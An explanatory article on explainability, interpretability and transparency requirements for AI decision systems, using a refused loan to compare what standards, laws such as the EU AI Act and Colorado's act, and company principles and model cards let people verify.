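# Explainability and interpretability requirements for AI systems, and whether they let people verify decisions

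## What explaining, interpreting and verifying an AI decision mean

Explainability requirements are laws, technical standards and company commitments that oblige organisations to be able to account for what their AI systems produce. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use such systems to make or support decisions about people. Many of these systems use models with millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can understand just by reading them. Governments and companies usually justify requiring explanations on the grounds that people should be able to trust the decisions and check them. But checking a decision can mean several things, and an explanation that is enough for one kind of check may be useless for another.

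### A refused loan and three checks

Suppose a lender rates loan applicants on a scorecard, a table of points, and approves anyone who reaches 50. One applicant has a missed payment on her credit file. She gets 40 points and the lender refuses her.

| Item | Maximum | Her points | Her points without the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Payment record | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Time at her address | 20 | 15 | 15 |
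| Total | 80 | 40 | 65 |

She may first want to know whether the missed payment ever happened. This is an *input check*, which means checking that the data about a person or case were correct. If the entry is an error, she scores 65 and the lender's rule approves her. She can check her bank statements, so she only needs the lender to tell her that her payment record counted against her and what the file contains.

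A *process check* tests whether the system reached its output in the way the explanation describes. Here, that means checking whether the lender really used this scorecard. A neural network may have made the decision, and the lender may have sent her the scorecard because it was easier to put in a letter. Or a loan officer may have turned her down for a reason the letter leaves out. She can add up the points and get 40, but this proves little, because a different procedure could also have led to a refusal. If one did, correcting her file may not help her.

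The *outcome check* tests whether refusing her was right, factually or legally. The factual question is whether she would have repaid. Nobody can observe that, because she never got the loan, so the lender can only look at whether earlier borrowers with similar scores repaid. The legal question might be whether giving points for a long stay at one address puts recent immigrants at an unlawful disadvantage. The refusal can be wrong on either count even if the lender applied its scorecard honestly to correct data.

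*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "explanation accuracy", whether an explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output, from "decision accuracy", whether the system's judgment was correct. A lender can accurately explain a wrong decision or misdescribe how it reached a correct one. The paper also notes that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

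### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

*Transparency* means disclosing that an organisation uses an AI system, what the system is for, what data it uses and how it was tested. *Explainability* is the ability to tell a person how the system reached an output. *Interpretability* is how well a person can understand a model or its output. Researchers also use the word for the study of a model's internal workings. A lender that discloses that it uses a scorecard to score applicants is being transparent. If it can also tell an applicant how she got her score of 40 points, its decision is explainable. The scorecard is interpretable because she can read it herself.

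Official definitions are less tidy. Those below come from three documents. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. ISO/IEC (2025) is a technical specification, TS 6254, from two international standards bodies.

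| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to those who interact with it | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | The meaning of the output, given what the system is for |
| OECD | Disclosing the use of AI, and enabling people to understand how a system is developed, trained and deployed | Enabling affected people to understand how an outcome came about, so that they can challenge it | No definition |
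| ISO/IEC | "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders" | What "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | Not distinguished from explainability |

The three definitions of transparency are similar, but they leave open how much information a person must receive. ISO/IEC adapted their definition from a 2022 standard and replaced "made available" with "communicated". A notice in a public register would arguably satisfy the old wording, while the new wording suggests that someone has to send the notice. Neither wording guarantees that the reader can understand it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that information can be available without being comprehensible. The OECD does not generally extend transparency to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and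 too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. A lender could therefore meet the OECD's standard without disclosing its scoring software.

Definitions of interpretability conflict. In NIST's scheme, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why". *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), reverses the last two, using interpretability for how a model functions internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. A lender whose model nobody can read might therefore satisfy NIST's notion of interpretability with a plain sentence on what a score of 40 means for a loan application, but it would not meet the Vector Institute's definition, because nobody could follow the model's logic.

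Writers also disagree about which term contains the others. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presents a taxonomy that places transparency and interpretability under explainability, whereas *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) puts transparency at the top. ISO/IEC concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as an umbrella term. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who work on explaining language software, and found no consensus on definitions. A company that promises an "interpretable" system therefore commits itself to very little unless it says which meaning it intends.

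Sources also disagree about how accurately an explanation must describe what produced a decision, and this disagreement matters more for verification. ISO/IEC allow an explanation to express either a *rationale* or a *justification*. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose the lender's system was a neural network that turned the applicant down mainly for her postcode. A letter citing the missed payment might still pass as a justification, if a missed payment is enough for a refusal under the lender's policy. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension and control over *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can therefore meet the ISO/IEC definition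 and still fail the process check. Phillips and colleagues are stricter and make explanation accuracy one of their four principles, though they too allow a simple explanation to leave out detail.

### One decision or the whole model

ISO/IEC call an explanation *local* if it describes how a model arrived at a single prediction, and *global* if it describes how the model arrives at its predictions in general. "You scored 5 of 30 on payment record and fell ten points short" is local. The full scorecard with its cut-off is global, and anyone who has it can work out local explanations. The applicant could see from it that full marks for income would have brought her to exactly 50, while full marks for time at her address would have left her at 45. She could also work out how the lender would score her neighbour, which she could not do from a letter about her own case.

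The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses its own terms, which can cause confusion. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* uses "outcome-based explanation" for one that clarifies the result of a specific decision in everyday language. Such an explanation is local, and it does not necessarily show whether the decision was right.

The scorecard is also a *readable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Short decision trees are too. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, because the model is itself the explanation. ISO/IEC describe a test called *simulatability*, which a model passes if a person can take the information, apply the criteria in their head and obtain the output. Access to the model is not enough, because, as ISO/IEC remark, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision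 process.

For models that fail the test, developers use *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method generates after the model has produced an output. Some estimate how much each input contributed to the output (LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods), and others state what change in the inputs would have produced a different decision. Many of these methods only need to give the model inputs and record its outputs, without access to its internal workings.

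The drawback of that convenience, according to Sheh and Monteath (2018) in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, is that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, and only one of them matches the process that produced those decisions. The applicant's refusal, for example, fits both "fewer than 50 points" and "any missed payment". Sheh and Monteath add that an end user may be unable to tell whether an explanation was drawn from the decision process or constructed around it. If a service robot takes a surprising route, a plausible story may be all its user needs, but they argue that accident investigations and legal compliance require the true reason. Even then, a literal record is not enough, because a printout of every weight in a neural network is faithful but nobody can use it.

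### Who wants to verify

The *affected person*, the person the lender is deciding about, knows her own circumstances better than anyone else, which equips her for the input check. But she sees only one decision and has no access to the system, so for the process check she depends on the lender's word or on someone with the power to inspect the system.

An official or professional who uses the output, such as a loan officer with the scorecard result on screen, has to carry out something like an outcome check before the decision takes effect. They often have to do this quickly, and they may have information about the case that the system lacks. ISO/IEC give the examples of a judge who wonders how far to rely on a bail risk score in a particular case, and a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it looks atypical. ISO/IEC also list a more self-interested reason such people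 may want an explanation, which is to justify their own actions to others. An explanation can serve that purpose without helping anyone catch a mistake.

If the law or a contract gives them access, auditors and regulators can examine the system itself and thousands of its decisions. They can rerun the scorecard on old applications to check whether the results match the lender's records, or compare refusal rates between groups. Much of what they need is documentation. The final draft of ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), a separate standard on transparency, describes transparency as supporting auditors who assess whether a system conforms to requirements.

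What each of these people can find out also depends on who built the system. The *provider*, which develops an AI system, is often a different organisation from the *deployer*, which uses it to make or support decisions. If the lender had bought a closed scoring product instead of writing its own scorecard, its staff might be no better able than the applicant to say how the product reached a score of 40.

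### Trust and appropriate reliance

Official documents often present trust as the purpose of making AI systems explainable. NIST, for instance, expects transparency to increase confidence in an AI system by promoting understanding, but it also cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Transparency could therefore increase confidence in an inaccurate or unfair system. If the missed payment on the applicant's file is an error, an explanation that persuades her to accept the refusal increases her trust but leaves her worse off.

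Research on how people use AI advice offers a better target, *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies with human participants, distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude towards a system, and from reliance, which is whether somebody acts on the advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. People can also rely on a system they distrust, as when an employee has to use it anyway.

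Suppose a scoring system gives a loan officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An officer who trusts it completely accepts them all, making 90 right decisions and over-relying on the system in the other ten. A more sceptical colleague rejects the ten wrong recommendations and five of the right ones, making 95 right decisions. The first officer would still score higher on a survey of trust and on a count of how often each agreed with the system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of their 22 studies used a sequential design, in which a participant typically answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again, so researchers can see whether the advice improved or worsened the answer.

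*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people checked an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agreed with its conclusion. A loan officer who already doubts an applicant may barely read the AI's explanation for refusing the loan, and so miss a flaw in it.

Appropriate reliance can be measured only when someone knows the right answer. Experimenters can choose tasks with known answers, but a lender usually cannot tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. People who deal with such decisions need another basis for accepting or rejecting those decisions.

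### Four views on how to verify a decision

There are four main views on what basis people should have for trusting an AI decision. The first is that organisations should explain a decision to the person it affects, who can then contest it. Advocates of interpretable models think such explanations are too weak for serious decisions, for which they would allow only models that people can follow themselves. Others favour testing and auditing systems across many cases, arguing that a single case seldom reveals error rates or unequal treatment. Finally, some researchers think verification requires looking inside the model through *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the internal features and computations that produce a neural network's outputs.

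## What governments' guidelines and laws require

Governments first addressed explainability through broad principles and have since turned some of these into legal duties. A principle can call for "meaningful information" without further detail, but a legal duty must specify who has to explain what, to whom and by when, and it usually has exceptions. These details determine how much applicants can check when they are refused.

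### The OECD and NIST principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it within weeks. An OECD review in 2024 concluded that it had become a useful reference for national policy. Principle 1.3 applies to "AI actors", meaning anyone actively involved in an AI system, from design to operation. They should help people understand in general what AI systems can and cannot do, and make people aware when they are dealing with one. They should also help people affected by a system to understand its output and to challenge it if it harms them.

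The OECD revised its AI principle on transparency and explainability in 2024. Under the 2019 version, people should have been able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the current version, organisations should provide that information, along with the sources of the data, to help people understand an output, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should still get information that enables them to do so, but the principle no longer specifies what that information is. A lender that considered its neural network too complicated to describe could say that a description was not feasible and still claim to follow the principle.

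In a 2021 NIST report, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for explainable AI systems. The Explanation principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons, of any quality, for its outputs. The Meaningful principle requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. A lender could meet both with a clear but false letter, so a third principle, Explanation Accuracy, requires the explanation to be correct. The fourth, Knowledge Limits, covers when a system should decline to answer. For example, software that identifies birds should report that it cannot find one in a photograph of an apple.

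NIST's principles are also voluntary, and NIST accepts that some systems need no explanation, but the principles are still useful for assessing legislation. Most of the laws below require some explanation, and many require it to be understandable, but almost none require anyone to show that the explanation is accurate.

The laws also differ a good deal. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, found that governments share a concern about people not knowing the factors behind AI decisions, but address it with different requirements.

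### What the EU AI Act requires providers to tell deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its main explanation duties for "high-risk" systems. These include sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and policing, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

If a provider concludes that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, it can document that assessment and avoid the high-risk rules, unless the system profiles people. The lender's scorecard might not count as an AI system if staff wrote the points table by hand, because the act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people have defined.

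*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups. They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation function may have little to report about how it reaches its outputs.

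Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a bank with a scoring product would have to give it instructions covering how accurate the scores were in testing and how to interpret a score of 40. The bank could then conclude that the scores are reasonably reliable on average and still not know why one applicant scored 40. Article 13 does not entitle the applicant to any of this information, because the instructions go to the bank.

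The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing its use understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. For example, a loan officer who knows about automation bias may still accept every score if they have only ten minutes per file.

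Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They can check the outcome by comparing the faces themselves, without an explanation of how the software found the match. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

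### Article 86 and when it applies

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

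"Main elements" could be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, the lender might write that it refuses anyone who scores below 50 and that the applicant scored 40. Those are arguably the main elements of the decision, but they would not help her find the missed payment on her file. A broader reading would include whatever lowered her score. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively, which favours the broader reading. The act's preamble also favours it, because it describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights.

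The article sets no deadline or format for the explanation. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already provides one for some automated decisions.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It delayed the start of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. This delay covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so it kept the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

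It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that legislators postponed three sections by number and would have named Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

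A deployer could also argue from Article 111, which the omnibus rewrote and which covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates. The act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, Article 111 would exempt a private bank that uses a 2025 scoring model from Article 86 unless the model's design changes significantly. A court may need to settle both points.

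Even if the right already applies, the duties that would make it practical are not yet in force. The omnibus postponed both Article 13, which requires providers to give deployers information about a high-risk system, and Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to one. For now, an applicant may have to guess that a system was involved before she can ask about it.

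### Colorado's move from reasons to roles

Among US states, Colorado has come closest to a general law on explaining automated decisions, and it has already rewritten that law once. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act applies even if a person makes the final decision. It exempts many hospitals, medical devices and insurers from most of its duties, at least where other rules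 already govern them, and excludes fraud-prevention tools.

Suppose a Denver company uses software to rank 80 job applicants and interviews the top 20. One man comes 45th and gets no interview.

The company must notify applicants before it uses the software. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting the man, the company must send him a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. "Software ranked the applications and we interviewed the 20 it placed highest" would probably be enough. The company must also explain his rights and tell him how to ask for more information.

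If the applicant asks, he can learn the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer has to provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. Developers must give deployers what they reasonably need for these notices, but may withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they are doing so. Deployers may withhold trade secrets from the applicant on the same condition.

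These clauses do not require the company to tell him why he came 45th. The act mentions the "principal factors" behind an output only in its definition of meaningful human review, which he can request "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not defer to the software by default. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors that produced the ranking. If a two-year gap in the man's employment lowered his ranking, the reviewer should be able to find that out, but the act does not require anyone to tell him.

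He can also have factual errors in his personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, he could correct the dates of a job but could not demand a different ranking by arguing that the software's ranking was wrong. The act therefore gives him some of what he needs for an input check, but he has to work out for himself which entries are worth checking.

The 2024 act that this one replaces, Senate Bill 24-205, required a fuller explanation of adverse decisions. The deployer had to state the principal reasons, including how and to what extent the AI system had contributed. It also had to carry out impact assessments, which the new act does not require. The new act defines human review more carefully. The 2024 act provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but did not require the reviewer to look at primary evidence or understand what had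 produced the output. The legislature postponed the 2024 act to June 2026 before replacing it.

Regulations could restore some of what was lost. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the notices, which may set standards for describing a system's role and add examples for particular sectors. The legislature wants consumers to receive "meaningful and understandable information", and the attorney general could cite that aim to ask for more detail. But the act does not list reasons among the things a notice must contain, and a company could object that rules meant to clarify the list cannot add to it. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of an extra post. Lenders are a partial exception because federal law already requires them to give reasons for refusing credit, and Colorado accepts the federal notice if it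 also contains what the state act requires.

### Other binding rules

California's rules on automated decisions, which its privacy agency issued under the state's consumer privacy law, require more explanation than Colorado's but cover fewer systems. From January 2027, if a consumer asks, a business must tell them what it used the technology for, how it used the output in the decision, and enough about the logic for them to understand how the technology processed their personal information. Trade secrets are exempt here too. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Denver company could avoid California's rules by having a trained recruiter, with the authority to change the result, analyse each ranking along with other relevant information. Even with that recruiter, the Colorado act would apply if the ranking still affected who got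 an interview.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives affected people a general right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result. Companies that supply or use "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and recruitment, must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. Both provisions apply only as far as explanation is technically feasible. A provider could argue that no one can state the "main criteria" a large neural network uses, and if that argument were accepted, providers of the most opaque systems would have the lightest duty to explain them.

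China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, lets people require an organisation to explain an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse such a decision if it is made solely by automated means. The law does not specify what the explanation must contain.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy that binds only federal departments, has one of the fullest lists of what an explanation should contain. It requires a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made, with stricter rules for systems that have a greater impact. The explanation should cover the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria applied to the data, and the system's output. It should also justify the decision and give the main factors behind it. A general explanation on a website can be enough for a low-impact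 system, but someone refused a benefit with the help of a higher-impact system should get an explanation of that refusal.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and covers the risks of all models that banks and insurers use, including AI. OSFI treats explainability as something institutions need to control their own models, and it expects people who did not build a model to review it. The guideline is not a statute and gives customers no right to an explanation, but a bank that ignores it is likely to face consequences.

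Australia requires the least. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions about people their computer programs make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use to make them. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision made by a person. These disclosures provide transparency but do not explain individual decisions. A refused applicant could learn from the policy that the lender uses payment records to decide on loans, but the policy would be the same for every applicant.

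### Voluntary guidance

UK law requires organisations to give people information about significant decisions that are fully automated, but most of the detail on how to explain AI comes from guidance. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute divides explanations into six types. The rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The others cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, safety and the system's wider impact. The guidance is not a statutory code, so organisations can depart from it if they meet their legal duties in another way.

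Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (second edition, 2020) recommends explaining how a model works and how it reached a particular prediction. If that is not practical, an organisation can document that the model gives the same result in the same circumstances, though the framework cautions that this is not equivalent to an explanation. A lender that reran the applicant's file and got 40 again would learn that the system is consistent, but not what produced the 40 or whether it was correct.

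Japan's AI Guidelines for Business call on companies to give stakeholders information as far as is reasonable and technically possible. The "Understandable by Design" principle in India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines is that systems should have explanations and disclosures that users and regulators can understand. Neither document creates an enforceable right to the reasons for a particular decision.

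### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Force | What to explain | To whom and when | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Principle 1.3 | Voluntary | Data sources, factors, processes or logic behind an output | Affected people; no set time | "Where feasible and useful" |
| NIST principles (Phillips and colleagues) | Voluntary | Evidence or reasons, accurately and understandably | Intended recipients; no set time | Some systems need no explanation |
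| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, how to interpret output | Deployers, with the system | Explanation of outputs only "where applicable" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Limitations and how to interpret output | People overseeing the system, during use | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Binding since August 2026, practical effect disputable | System's role and main elements of the decision | Affected person, on request | Critical infrastructure; restrictions in other laws |
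| Colorado SB 26-189 | Binding from January 2027 | The decision and the system's role; data types and sources on request | Affected person, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Trade secrets; "principal factors" only for the reviewer |
| California rules | Binding from January 2027 | Purpose, logic, and use of the output | Consumer, on request | Trade secrets; decisions with real human involvement |
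| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026 | Result, main criteria, outline of training data | Affected people; no set time | Technical feasibility |
| China, personal information law | Binding since 2021 | The decision; contents unspecified | Affected person, on request | Decisions without a major effect |
| Canada, federal directive | Binding on federal departments | Role, data, criteria, output, principal factors | Affected person, depending on impact level | Lighter duty for low-impact systems |
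| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Supervisory guideline from May 2027 | How models work, as far as risk control requires | The institution and its supervisor | No right for customers |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Binding from 10 December 2026 | Kinds of information and of decisions | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | No account of individual decisions |
| UK, Singapore, Japan and India guidance | Voluntary | Varies, from reasons to general disclosure | Varies | No enforceable right of its own |

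### Explanation without proof

Most of the binding rules that protect affected people require the organisation using the system to give them some account of its decision, either automatically or on request, and usually only if the decision is serious or adverse. Trade-secret protection or a feasibility test limits what the account must include. The rules differ on whether it must give reasons. Canada's directive clearly requires reasons, Article 86 may require them, and Colorado's notice need not include them.

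Almost none of these rules requires the organisation to show that its explanation is true. Lying is still not lawful, since a lender that knowingly sent a false explanation could hardly call it "meaningful" and might also break general consumer-protection law. The case is harder when the lender believes its explanation. Suppose again that a neural network refuses the applicant mainly because of her postcode, but a separate explanation tool identifies the missed payment as decisive, and the lender passes this on in good faith. The explanation is clear, in plain language, on time and addressed to the right person, and no rule in the table clearly requires the lender to run the test that would expose the mistake.

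Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report the accuracy the system achieved in testing and the metrics they used. If the system has a function that explains its outputs, providers must describe it, but they don't have to report how often its explanations are correct. Part of the reason may be that legislators had no established test to write into law. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2021 that there were no settled measures of explanation accuracy.

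Regulators are better placed than applicants to check a company's explanations. The same European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk rules gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them. It can order the companies it supervises to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can bring in independent experts and auditors. A company that replies to its requests with incorrect or misleading information faces a fine, and one that gives wrong explanations during an inspection can face daily penalties until it corrects them. The AI Office can therefore compare what a company tells it with what the system does, while Article 86 entitles the applicant only to the explanation.

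## What companies' guidelines promise and what companies publish

Companies began publishing principles for AI before most of these laws existed, and they can promise more than the law requires. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. But it counted disclosure, explainability and interpretability together, so the total does not show how many organisations had promised to explain a decision to the person it affected. Companies' own guidelines vary a good deal on this.

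### Who is promised an explanation

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), a set of requirements for its product teams, gives the most detail. If a system is meant to inform decisions by or about people, the team must identify who will use its output and whom the decisions will affect. The team must design the system so that both groups can interpret its behaviour well enough to make informed decisions. It must also choose a way to test whether they can, run the test before release and record the results. If the results fall short of the team's criteria, the team must agree a plan with internal reviewers for managing the gap, so a poor result does not automatically stop a release.

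Few laws require anyone to test an explanation on the people who will read it. Most laws also don't require anyone to check that the explanation is accurate, and neither does Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The standard recommends a toolkit for estimating how inputs affect a system's behaviour, but teams don't have to use it. The standard binds only Microsoft's own teams, so an applicant could not invoke it against a bank that uses Microsoft's software.

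Google has dropped the promise of explanations from its AI principles. In 2018 it promised to design AI systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", though it did not define which explanations were relevant. It replaced those principles in February 2025. The current text, *Our AI Principles*, keeps human oversight and feedback but does not mention explanations, appeals or transparency. In a progress report, Google (2026) says the revised principles still guide its work. The change does not prove that Google's products explain less than they did, but users who want reasons can no longer cite the 2018 promise.

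IBM wants technology companies to be clear about who trains their AI systems, on what data and, "most importantly, what went into their algorithm's recommendations". The last phrase could mean the factors behind one recommendation or the kinds of data the system uses in general. Elsewhere, IBM says users must be able to see how a service works and understand its strengths and limitations, partly to judge whether it suits their situation. In a loan decision the user is the lender, and IBM does not say what the applicant should receive.

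Two financial companies come closer to the applicant's position. The German insurer Allianz announced in March 2026, in *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, that every AI decision must be explainable and that a human always takes over when a customer complains. Its example is pet insurance in Germany, where software reads vets' invoices and pays claims automatically while staff check samples. A dog owner who thought the software had paid her too little could therefore get a person to look at the claim, which would be an outcome check. Allianz does not say whether she would also learn why the software paid that amount. Its fuller statement of principles, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promises only "suitable levels of interpretability" according to risk.

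The other is the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. CommBank's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence* states that people should be able to readily understand an AI system's outputs, reproduce them and, "where appropriate", contest them. The bank also judges decisions involving AI by the standards it would apply to decisions made entirely by humans. This gives a customer some basis for arguing that an outcome was wrong, although the bank does not promise to send her the reasons for it.

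| Company | On single decisions | On the system | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People can interpret the system's behaviour | Capabilities, limitations, evidence of accuracy | Decision-makers and affected people; documentation for customers and developers |
| Google, 2018 | "Relevant explanations, and appeal" | Transparency about the use of data | Unspecified |
| Google, since 2025 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | No one in particular |
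| IBM | What went into a recommendation | Who trained it, on what data; strengths and limitations | Mainly users |
| Allianz | Every decision explainable; a human handles complaints | Purpose; notice that a customer is dealing with AI | Customers, for notices and complaints; unspecified for explanations |
| CommBank | Outputs that people can understand and sometimes contest | How it operates, in plain language | Unspecified |

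These companies are most specific when describing information about the system, which is often intended for business customers. Microsoft, for example, must publish a system's intended uses, its limitations, and evidence of its accuracy, including how far that evidence applies to uses the company has not tested. It must also tell customers about groups of people for whom the system may work less well. For services that other companies build products on, Microsoft puts this information in a Transparency Note, which it describes as a way to help customers understand its AI.

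### Model cards and system cards

The best-known document of this kind is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A developer publishes this short document with a trained model. It identifies the model and its developer, lists the uses the developer intended and those it advises against, and describes the training and test data. It also reports the model's performance, with separate results for different groups of people or conditions, and notes ethical concerns and other caveats.

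Suppose the company that supplies the lender's scoring model publishes a card showing that the model correctly predicted whether borrowers would repay for 90% of those who had lived in the country for more than five years, but for only 78% of more recent arrivals. A regulator could start an outcome check from those figures, because they suggest that the model is less reliable for recent immigrants. An applicant who arrived last year would learn that the model makes more mistakes about people like her, but not whether it made one about her. She could not use the card for an input check, since it does not contain her file, or for a process check, since it does not describe how the model reached her score.

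Developers of *foundation models*, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, often publish longer documents called system cards, which cover both a model and the safeguards around it. They typically report how the model performed on standard tests, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Some also include research on the model's internal workings.

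OpenAI's disclosures about o3, its flagship model in early 2025, show what such documentation covers and omits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) credited OpenAI with publishing risk tests from before the release, naming outside evaluators and reporting how effective its safeguards were. The index gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. It also found that the o3 system card contained much less information than the earlier GPT-4 card about how OpenAI enforced its usage policies. The GPT-4 card had described a mix of human reviewers and automated detection, with penalties ranging from warnings to bans.

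A bank building a loan assistant could use this information to decide whether o3 was safe enough to consider. The bank would still have to run its own tests of the assistant on loan applications, because general tests of a model do not measure how often a product built on it makes mistakes.

Readers also have to take many of the published results on trust. Twelve of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

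### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on how much they disclose. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover how a company made its flagship model, including the data, labour and computing power it used. 30 cover the model, its tests and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

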